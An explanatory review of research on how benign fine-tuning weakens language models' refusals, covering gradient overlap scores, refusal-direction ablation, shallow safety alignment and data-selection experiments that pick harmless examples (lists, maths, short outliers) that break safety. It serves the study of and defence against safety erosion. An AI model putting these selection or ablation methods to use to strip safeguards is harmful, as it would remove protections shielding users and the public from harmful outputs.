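# Why fine-tuning data whose gradients resemble those of harmful data weakens a model's refusals

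## Refusals, harmless training data and the question of mechanism

A large language model continues text, and developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further. Part of that training teaches the assistant to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Companies and private users often then train the released assistant on their own examples, to give it a house style or knowledge of a field. This step, called fine-tuning, can weaken refusals even when it is benign, meaning that the examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning as routine for ordinary users, and think that most well-intentioned developers do not know they are deploying a model with reduced safety.

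Some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared the gradients of harmless examples with those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples that matched best weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on a random selection. There is good evidence that such gradient overlap scores often identify the damaging examples, but much less agreement on why. The scores may reflect how strongly an example affects some internal structure that produces refusals. They may also reflect something that only correlates with the damage, such as the format of the answers or a general tendency to return the model to its state before safety training.

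### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two stages. They first train it to reproduce suitable responses to a set of requests, including refusals of harmful ones. Human raters then compare alternative responses to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict the raters' preferences and use its predictions as the reward. Direct preference optimisation trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

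The first stage can be enough by itself. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took harmful queries from a public dataset, had GPT-4o write an explicit refusal for each, and trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 10,000 such pairs. Before this extra training, the models answered 6.2% and 7.3% of harmful test requests, respectively. Afterwards they answered none, and a version with only 256 safety examples also reached zero. Throughout, developers specify only the behaviour, and researchers have to find out later which weights produce it.

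### What fine-tuning minimises

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example is a request *x* with a response *y* of *N* tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token *t* of the response, given the request and the earlier response tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is low when the model would have written nearly the same response.

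The formula has no term for preserving what the model could already do, including refusing requests. If a change in the model's parameters lowers the loss on cooking questions and also makes refusals rarer, the objective does not penalise it. The formula also gives every token the same weight. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) examined a legal question-answering dataset in which citation strings took up 81% of the total weight and the answers themselves 5%. An example's effect on a model may therefore depend more on its form than on its subject, which is one reason to take answer format seriously as a rival explanation for the scores.

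The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, so two examples with similar gradients change the weights in similar ways. The usual measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With only two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a cosine of 0.96. Doubling one gradient would double the inner product but leave the cosine unchanged.

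Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A* whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* sets how thin the two matrices are, and α is a scaling factor. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank of 8. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA also limits the directions in which the weights can move, so a finding under LoRA may not hold under full fine-tuning, and vice versa.

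### How researchers count refusals

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged by some stated method. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but researchers also use it when there is no attacker. Two sets of test requests are common. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their usage policies.

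The simplest way to judge a response is keyword matching, which searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The alternative is to have another language model judge the response. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, had it rate the harm from 1 to 5, and counted only a score of 5 as a successful attack.

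The methods disagree, sometimes by a wide margin. For the same outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues got a rate of 44.6% with keyword matching and 31.8% with the GPT-4 judge. For a Llama model fine-tuned on openly harmful data, He and colleagues got 95.3% with keyword matching and 65.8% with a GPT-3.5 judge. In one case, the test request was for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote an article that found no link. Keyword matching counted this as a success because the article contained no refusal phrase. In another case, the model gave instructions for smuggling, and keyword matching counted them as a refusal because they contained the word "illegal".

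Model judges and trained classifiers can also give inconsistent results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluation methods to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from one Llama model, one classifier counted 1.9% as successes and another counted 7.7%. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. The choice of judge can even change which of two models appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded less often on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%) but more often under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

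A model damaged by fine-tuning may produce incoherent text, which makes safety verdicts unreliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of such text and scores harmfulness separately from compliance. Attack success rates are therefore best compared within a study. Keyword matching can also skew conclusions about mechanism, because it detects the disappearance of stock apologies, which mostly come at the start of a response. An experimenter who relies on it will tend to find that fine-tuning acts on the opening words, even if it has other effects.

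### The 2023 finding and its repetitions

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. One pass over either collection made both models answer more harmful requests, although nobody had deliberately put harmful content in the data. The increase was smaller than with openly harmful data, where fine-tuning on ten examples led Llama to answer 50.0% of harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 88.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the model might forget its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict.

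Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on later open models with far less data. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI for fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | whole set, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | whole set, OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
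| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Guo and colleagues made five passes over their 100 examples, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. The 2023 experiments had already found that higher rates and smaller batches generally do more harm, so these results don't show that newer models are more fragile. Training all the weights in this way also lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is better evidence of damage to refusals in particular, because the model still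 scored 65.3% on MMLU. Qwen barely changed under the same treatment, so the effect varies greatly between models.

Wang and colleagues also saw safety scores fall in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat during LoRA training on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that safety fell substantially in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though again by less than after training on harmful data. Computing a gradient requires access to the weights, so research on overlap scores uses open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. It is unknown how far the findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

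### Three accounts of where refusal sits

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

One account of refusal is based on the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which requests the model refuses differ from those it answers. Removing the residual stream vector's component along this direction suppresses refusal. Wan and colleagues tried this on two Llama models, and it was far more effective than an attack that relies on the wording of the prompt, according to all eight of their evaluation methods.

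Another explanation is that refusal depends on a small set of safety-critical parameters, or on a few layers, which a researcher can damage without harming other abilities as much. Benign fine-tuning would then weaken refusals by overwriting those weights.

According to the account known as shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, and the rest of the response follows from them. He and colleagues suggest that harmless lists in the training data may weaken refusals by shifting the model's opening from an apology to "1."

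These may describe one mechanism at three levels. Weights in certain layers could write the refusal direction into the residual stream, and the size of that component could set the probability that the first word is an apology. A single change would then show up in all three kinds of measurement. The levels can also change separately, since fine-tuning might leave the model's internal signal of harm in place and disturb only how later layers use it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports something similar in models that take speech as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

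### What a mechanistic explanation has to establish

To say that overlap scores work because they detect pressure on one of these structures is to assert a chain of four links:

1. The example has a high score.
2. Training on the example presses on the structure.
3. The structure changes.
4. Refusals fall because of that change.

This is a claim of mediation, meaning that one thing causes another through a third. A correlation between high scores and lost refusals shows that the two are related, but not whether the proposed third factor connects them.

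Suppose a town council notices that water pipes burst most often under the streets it salts most heavily. The salt may be seeping into the ground and corroding the pipes until they burst. But frost also bursts pipes, and the council puts the most salt on the coldest streets, so the correlation could be just as strong if no salt ever reached a pipe. In that case, the council could still use its salting records to decide where to send repair crews, but switching to a gentler salt would save no pipes. To find out whether salt is the cause, an engineer would have to look for salt around the pipes and corrosion on them, then shield some pipes from salt to see whether they last longer.

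Overlap scores could correlate with damage to refusals without measuring its cause. Experiments that train one copy of a model on high-scoring examples and another on random ones show that the high-scoring examples cause more damage, but not which of their properties is responsible. If most high-scoring examples are also numbered lists, the list format may be the cause. He et al. ran into a similar problem. When they ranked examples by similarity to harmful data alone, the lowest-ranked examples also damaged refusals, and they suspected confounding factors that the score did not capture.

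Measuring the structure before and after training is not enough to establish the mechanism, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. A shift in the refusal direction and a loss of refusals could be separate effects of the same training. Guo and colleagues distinguish observation from intervention. They first measure signals of refusal in the residual stream, then transplant activations from one model into another to see whether refusals return. Transplants show that a structure controls refusal, but not whether high-scoring examples weaken refusals by changing it. To test this, an experimenter would train on the same high-scoring examples while holding the structure fixed, and measure how much of the loss of refusals remains. The experimenter would also have to check that the model still learned the examples, since a constraint that blocked all learning would preserve refusals too.

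## What a gradient overlap score measures: a derivation from one training step

A gradient overlap score estimates how much a training step on a harmless example would lower the model's loss on harmful ones. A short calculation gives this estimate and shows what kinds of similarity can give a harmless example a high score.

### From one step to a score

Take a harmless training example *z*, and a harmful request with a compliant answer, *z′*. One step of plain gradient descent on *z* moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(z; θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on *z′* changes by about its own gradient times that movement, so it falls by

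$$L(z';\theta) - L(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla L(z;\theta), \nabla L(z';\theta)\rangle$$

If two examples have gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 24, so a step on one with a learning rate of 0.001 would lower the loss on the other by about 0.024. If the inner product were negative, the step would make the harmful answer less likely. The formula compares only the examples' gradients and doesn't include their subject.

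*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. Its method, TracIn, adds up the product over every step that used the example. Replaying every step is impractical, so in practice TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. This may make the estimate less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Garima and colleagues tested the one-step formula on a network of about 240,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. A seven-billion-weight language model is nearly 30,000 times larger, so this test is only weak evidence that the formula is as accurate for a model that size.

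*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) uses this calculation to choose fine-tuning data. Given a few examples of a task, the method finds training examples with similar gradients. It trains the model briefly on a random sample, computes LoRA gradients at several checkpoints, and compresses each gradient into 8,192 numbers in a way that roughly preserves inner products. He et al. replaced the task examples with harmful answers and computed gradients only at the starting weights, so their score describes the first step of fine-tuning.

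### The score in practice

Their final version compares each example with two reference sets:

$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

Here *g*(*z*) is the example's gradient, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of the harmful anchor, which by default is ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of the safe anchor, which pairs the same requests with refusals or other safe responses. An example scores highly if a training step on it would lower the loss on harmful answers more than the loss on safe ones. It could also score highly without making harmful answers more likely, if it made refusals less likely.

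Plain inner products favour short answers. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel in a long answer, so long answers tend to have smaller gradients. When Xia et al. used inner products to select training data for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the selected examples were on average less than a fifth as long as randomly chosen ones. A model trained on them scored 37.4, against 38.9 for random data. With cosine similarity, the selected examples were almost as long as random ones and the score rose to 41.5. He et al. found the same bias towards short sequences and also normalised the gradients to the same norm.

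Normalising removes the effect of gradient size, but the predicted fall in loss depends on the inner product, which includes it. An example the model has almost learned has a small gradient and would barely move the weights, yet after normalisation it can score as highly as one that would move them a long way. Answer length may also matter for reasons other than gradient size. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a related score to remove the 20% of a large training set that best matched harmful answers. In six of the set's eleven main subsets, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than those kept. In two others they were slightly longer, so shortness alone doesn't explain which examples were removed.

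He and colleagues computed gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, because the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing. Fine-tuning on data selected with ten tokens led to an attack success rate of 54.8%, compared with 44.8% for five tokens. Reducing the number of harmful anchors from ten to five had a larger effect, cutting the rate to 17.1%.

A ten-token score measures only the start of a response. Its success is consistent with fine-tuning weakening refusals through their opening words, but it doesn't rule out effects later in the response, because examples that overlap at the start may also overlap later. Reddy and colleagues used whole documents instead, and models trained on their filtered data were also harder to attack, so the restriction to ten tokens doesn't seem essential.

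### Similar errors and similar activations

To see what makes two gradients similar, consider a single linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*. At token position *t*, let $a_t$ be the input vector, or activation. Let $\delta_t$ be the error, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each number in the layer's output grew slightly. The gradient for this layer is

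$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a table in which every entry of the error is multiplied by every entry of the activation. For two examples, with positions *t* in the first and *s* in the second, the inner product of the gradients becomes

$$\langle \nabla_W L(z), \nabla_W L(z')\rangle = \sum_t\sum_s (\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)$$

Garima and colleagues derived this identity for single inputs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses it to compare training examples without building their full gradients, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes it exactly for text by going through all pairs of token positions. *AlphaToken* (2026) applies it to individual tokens, which avoids averaging over an answer in which some tokens help and others don't.

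Each pair of positions contributes the similarity of the errors multiplied by the similarity of the activations, so a pair adds nothing if either is zero. The score for the whole model is the sum of these contributions over all layers. High overlap generally requires the model to be in similar internal states at some point in both examples and to need similar corrections there.

In the final layer, the error is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) builds its analysis of fine-tuning on this difference. In earlier layers, the error is the same difference carried back through the layers above. Attention also carries some of it back to the request's tokens, so the request's wording affects the score even though the loss covers only the response.

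The overlap score isn't specific to refusal, because the activation product sums over every direction in the residual stream, not just the refusal direction. Two examples could overlap because they share a topic, a language or a layout. Reddy and colleagues, who used only harmful answers as their reference, removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests and responses. One removed example was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Training on a refusal should make refusals more likely, so that example may have scored high just because it shared a subject with the harmful answers.

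### An illustration with three tokens

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the first token of a response can only be "Sure", "1." or "I", which starts a refusal. The first token is convenient to analyze because the model's state there depends only on the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too often, also limits its analysis to this token to keep the calculation manageable.

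| | "I" | "Sure" | "1." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after a harmful request | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error if the target is a harmful answer starting "1." | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Error if the target is a refusal | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prediction after a harmless request for a list | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Error if the target is "1." | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| Error if the target is "Sure" | 0.02 | −0.62 | 0.60 |

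For simplicity, consider only the final layer and set the activation similarity of the two requests to 1, so that the overlap equals the product of the errors. For the harmless list and the harmful answer, that is

$$0.90\times0.02 + 0.05\times0.38 + (-0.95)\times(-0.40) = 0.417$$

Only 0.018 of this total comes from the refusal token, while 0.380 comes from "1." If the harmless answer starts with "Sure" instead, the overlap is −0.583, even if the request and the rest of the answer stay the same. A shared format is therefore enough to produce overlap, even when the training example barely affects the refusal token.

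The safe anchor changes little here. The list answer's overlap with the refusal is −0.003, so its two-anchor score is 0.420, and the score for "Sure" is −0.580. Both anchors contain the same request, so the model's first-token prediction is the same for both. Subtracting one error from the other cancels that prediction and leaves (1, 0, −1). At this token, the score therefore measures only how strongly training on an example pushes the model towards "1." over "I".

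Normalising would disturb the cancellation, because a model that already refuses has a very small gradient on refusals, which normalising scales up. He et al. nevertheless found the safe anchor essential for ranking examples properly. The anchor's value presumably comes from normalisation, or from the later tokens and earlier layers that the illustration leaves out.

Overlap that comes from format can still weaken refusals. When training makes "1." more likely after a harmful request, other tokens must lose probability, and "I" holds most of it. A training step shifts the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, in the direction opposite to the error. With a deliberately large learning rate of 5, one step on the list answer lowers the probability of "I" after the harmful request from 0.90 to 0.68, raises "1." from 0.05 to 0.31, and lowers the third option from 0.05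 to 0.01. The chance of a refusal drops by 22 percentage points, even though the training example had nothing to do with refusing.

The score is misleading for the "Sure" answer. Its overlap with the harmful answer is negative, yet a training step of the same size on it leaves the model with a 0.42 chance of starting its reply to the harmful request with "I" and a 0.58 chance of starting with "Sure". This displaces the refusal even more than the list does. The overlap is negative because the harmful anchor begins with "1." If the anchor had begun with "Sure", the overlap would be 0.637 for the "Sure" answer and −0.363 for the list. The score therefore partly measures whether a harmless answer opens in the same way as the anchor's harmful ones. The examples He and colleagues selected were mainly lists when the anchor used illegal activities and included many more maths questions when it used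 hate speech, though that swap changed the topic as well as the wording.

In a full model, the layers below the last one can also link different tokens. Training that raises the logit of "1." may also raise that of "First" if the model represents the two similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describe these links with a matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much pushing each logit up or down for one request changes each logit for another. In the illustration, pushing a token's logit affects only the logit of the same token, so similar openings with different wording would show no special overlap.

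Real overlaps are also much smaller than those in the illustration. He et al. measured an average cosine of 0.05 between the gradients of lists and those of harmful examples, 0.01 for GSM8K, and about −0.04 for random selections. These correspond to angles of roughly 87, 89 and 92 degrees, so even the gradients of lists are almost at right angles to those of harmful examples. The sign fits the theory, but the ranking depends on small differences in cosine.

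### What the derivation leaves out

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and each step changes the gradients that determine the next. He and colleagues' standard run has 25 steps, with 100 examples, batches of 20 and five passes. Xia and colleagues found that including gradients from the warm-up training improved their selections, and concluded that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. A score computed only at the starting weights can't account for those changes, or for second-order effects that may build up over a run. However, Xia and colleagues started with models that had received no instruction tuning. A chat model's gradients may be more stable because it has already been instruction-tuned.

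Most developers also fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients can then move as far as weights with large ones. Suppose the training gradient is (10, 0.1) and the harmful gradient is (0.1, −5). Their inner product is 0.5, so plain gradient descent should make the harmful answer slightly more likely. Early in training, however, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Replacing the training gradient with (1, 1) gives an inner product of −4.9, so the harmful answer should become less likely.

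Studies disagree on how much the choice of optimiser matters in practice. Xia and colleagues selected training data using scores adapted to Adam and scores based on plain gradient descent. The resulting models averaged 50.5 and 49.7 respectively on three benchmarks, against 46.0 for random data. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found a much larger discrepancy. They estimated each example's average contribution to performance by retraining a model on many random subsets, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.06. Noise in the retraining estimates would lower that correlation, and elsewhere they report figures of both 0.11 and 0.74 for how well scores based on plain gradient descent track contributions under Adam. These results suggest that the optimiser can change which examples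 matter, but they are too inconsistent to put a reliable number on the effect.

The derivation also assumes that each step trains on a single example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes TracIn's ideal case, with one example per step and plain gradient descent, as unrealistic in practice. To first order, using a batch only divides each example's influence by the batch size, so the ranking stays the same. But He et al. found that batch size affected how much damage their selected examples did. After one pass over the 100 highest-scoring examples, the attack success rate was 55.8% with batches of 10 and 48.8% with batches of 20.

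They suggest that small batches suit a score that is computed for each example separately. Yet the rate for the lowest-scoring examples rose even more, from 7.3% with batches of 20 to 23.5% with batches of 10. Halving the batch size also doubles the number of steps, which could explain why both selections became more harmful.

The largest gap is between the loss on harmful answers and the model's refusals. Even in ordinary data selection, Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss on a task didn't always mean better accuracy. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives the first-order change in a more relevant quantity, the probability that the model's response is aligned, which for a harmful request usually means a refusal. Its formula weights each token position by the probability that the model would write the preceding tokens itself. If the model opens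 with "1." only 5% of the time, every position after "1." has a weight of at most 0.05. The loss on a harmful answer weights all its tokens equally, so a training step could lower that loss by making the later tokens more likely while hardly affecting refusals. This supports restricting the score to the opening of a response, though weighting even the first ten tokens equally is only a rough approximation.

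Huang and colleagues also show that a given change in the logits has more effect when *p*, the probability of an aligned response, is closer to one half. The effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for a model that refuses 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that refuses half the time, so damage can accelerate as refusals weaken. In the three-token illustration, their formula predicts the same initial effect on refusals for the list answer and the "Sure" answer, even though the two answers' overlaps with the harmful answer have opposite signs. With the learning rate of 5, the predicted fall in the probability of refusal is just over 0.01 in both cases, while the actual falls are 0.22 and 0.48.

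## Data-selection experiments: how well overlap predicts lost refusals

Lowering a model's loss on harmful answers doesn't necessarily make it refuse less often, so researchers have to fine-tune models to find out whether overlap scores identify the damaging examples. Some train a model on a few high-scoring examples and count how many harmful requests it then answers. Others delete high-scoring examples from a large training set and check whether the model trained on the rest is safer. Both kinds of experiment suggest that the scores do identify damaging examples. However, training on examples selected by the size of their gradients, without comparing them to harmful data, can weaken refusals about as much, and rewriting the training answers as lists weakens them nearly as much.

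### The original experiment

Luxi He and colleagues used keyword filters to remove harmful content and examples of refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then selected the 100 examples with the highest scores from each dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection five times with different random seeds and gave the resulting models the AdvBench requests. A GPT-3.5 judge rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

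They also tried representation matching, which takes less compute because it doesn't use gradients. It takes the model's final internal vector at the last token of each answer and selects the harmless examples whose vectors are most similar to those of harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
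| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Highest gradient overlap, both anchors | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Lowest gradient overlap, both anchors | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| Highest gradient overlap, harmful anchor only | 46.6% (17.2) | 4.9% (1.2) |
| Lowest gradient overlap, harmful anchor only | 53.1% (10.5) | 47.9% (16.1) |
| Highest representation similarity | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
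| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the requests. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the share it answered to 65.8%, so the best-matching Alpaca examples did as much damage as harmful ones. They also did more damage than the full Alpaca dataset, but that comparison isn't direct because the training settings differed. The runs on whole datasets made one pass with batches of 128, while the runs on selections made five passes with batches of 20.

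Resemblance to harmful data is a poor predictor without the safe anchor. When examples were scored with the harmful anchor alone, the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as the highest-scoring ones, and on Dolly the lowest-scoring examples did more. Subtracting similarity to the safe anchor removes similarities that an example has with both the harmful and safe sets, such as a shared topic.

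The safe anchor may even account for most of the selection method's effect, since adding it raised the result for the top Dolly examples from 4.9% to 53.3%. He and colleagues did not rank examples by the safe anchor alone, which would have shown whether distance from refusals is enough to predict lost refusals.

Even the two-anchor ranking doesn't predict damage consistently. On Alpaca, the lowest-scoring examples did less damage than random ones, as the theory predicts. On Dolly, they appear to have done more, though results varied so much between runs that this may be noise. The experiment also tests only the extremes of the ranking. The top 100 examples are about 0.2% of Alpaca's roughly 52,000, so the comparison reveals little about how well the score ranks the examples in between.

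These results all use ten examples about illegal activities as the harmful anchor. With ten hate-speech examples instead, the highest-scoring selection still led to a higher rate than the lowest-scoring one (40.2% versus 11.1%), but the gap was smaller.

### Transfer to other models

He and colleagues trained three other models on the Alpaca examples they had selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attack success rates were higher after training on these examples than on random ones: 61.8% versus 28.8% in Llama-2-13B-Chat, 43.3% versus 25.9% in Llama-3-8B-Chat, and 48.8% versus 34.2% in Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. Those differences are 33, 17 and 15 percentage points, compared with 54 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Dolly, the difference was about 45 points in both Llama-2 models.

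Individual weights in one model have no obvious counterparts in a model from another family, so the score must partly reflect something the models share, perhaps a tendency to begin refusals with the same few words. The weaker transfer to Llama-3 and Gemma suggests that the score also reflects properties of the particular model. But those models also differ in how easily fine-tuning damages them, and Gemma's runs used a lower learning rate, so it is unclear how much the score depends on shared properties and how much on model-specific ones.

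### Lists and mathematics

Of the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, 45 were requests for lists, and about half of the selected Dolly examples had answers that began like lists. With the hate-speech anchor, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were maths questions or unit conversions. He and colleagues tested these formats directly by using keywords to find list and maths requests in Alpaca and training on 100 random examples of each. The attack success rate was 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for maths, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds.

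The researchers then rewrote the answers in a random selection as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. That increase was about four-fifths as large as the one from gradient selection. Because the rewriting mostly changed only the format, this result is much stronger evidence that format causes damage than the number of lists in the top 100 is.

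Format and gradient overlap may be compatible explanations. As the three-token illustration showed, a numbered opening can increase an example's overlap with harmful answers that open the same way. The study doesn't report overlap scores for the rewritten answers, so it is unclear whether those scores rose along with the damage.

The average cosines fit this explanation only roughly. Lists and GSM8K both had slightly positive cosines with harmful examples, and both were more damaging than random Alpaca data. But 100 random GSM8K examples led to a rate of 41.0%, about the same as for lists, although their average cosine was only a fifth as large. The two-anchor score might track the damage better, because these cosines compare examples only with the harmful anchor, which was unreliable by itself.

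The format varies less in GSM8K, because every example is a worked school maths problem. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples led to a rate of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring. Overlap therefore seems to measure more than the broad difference between lists, maths and prose. The low-scoring examples may also have taught the model slightly less. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with the low-scoring examples and to 21.0% with the high-scoring ones, though the difference between the two sets is within the variation between runs.

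Representation matching failed on the same dataset. Its top 100 examples led to a rate of 18.3% and its bottom 100 to 47.3%. He and colleagues note that a representation doesn't show how training on an example would change the model. In the linear-layer formula, gradient overlap depends on how similar both the activations and the errors are, and representation matching roughly measures only the similarity of activations. It may have worked on Alpaca because its top selections there were all lists, whose shared format probably made their errors similar too.

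### Selecting by gradient size

A harmful anchor isn't necessary for finding damaging examples. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, used self-influence, which is the overlap of an example's gradient with itself:

$$\langle g(z), g(z)\rangle = \lVert g(z)\rVert^2$$

The squared length of an example's gradient is large when one training step on that example would greatly reduce its loss, which tends to happen when the model gives the answer a low probability. Guan and colleagues reasoned that harmful answers are outliers for a safety-trained model, so training on harmless outliers might change the model in a similar way.

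They adjusted the score to favour longer answers, selected 100 examples from each dataset and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the model's responses to HEx-PHI were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings over three runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Two-anchor overlap score | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Length-adjusted self-influence | 3.47 | 3.71 |

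He et al. normalised their gradients, so their score uses only gradient direction, while self-influence uses only gradient size. The two scores have no information in common, yet they were about equally good at finding damaging examples. Both may give high ranks to examples with some third property, such as an answer format that the model wouldn't have used. Alternatively, there may be more than one way to weaken refusals.

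Some evidence suggests that the two selections change the model differently. Guan and colleagues trained the damaged models further on 2,000 ordinary examples from either Dolly or a set of clinical questions. Most of the damage from their own selection persisted, while the damage from the two-anchor selection faded much faster. Models with similar harm ratings can therefore differ in how easily they recover.

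Answer length complicates the result, because more than 90% of the examples with the highest self-influence had very short answers before the adjustment. Guan and colleagues tested length separately by training on random examples grouped by answer length. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens severely damaged safety on one category of harmful requests, although it also made the models less useful. One model replied only "Cocaine" when asked to recommend an addictive medicine.

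They attribute this to shallow safety alignment. The loss averages over tokens, so the first token carries a third of the weight in a three-token answer but only a hundredth in a 100-token answer. Training on short answers therefore puts more weight on the opening, where a refusal would normally begin.

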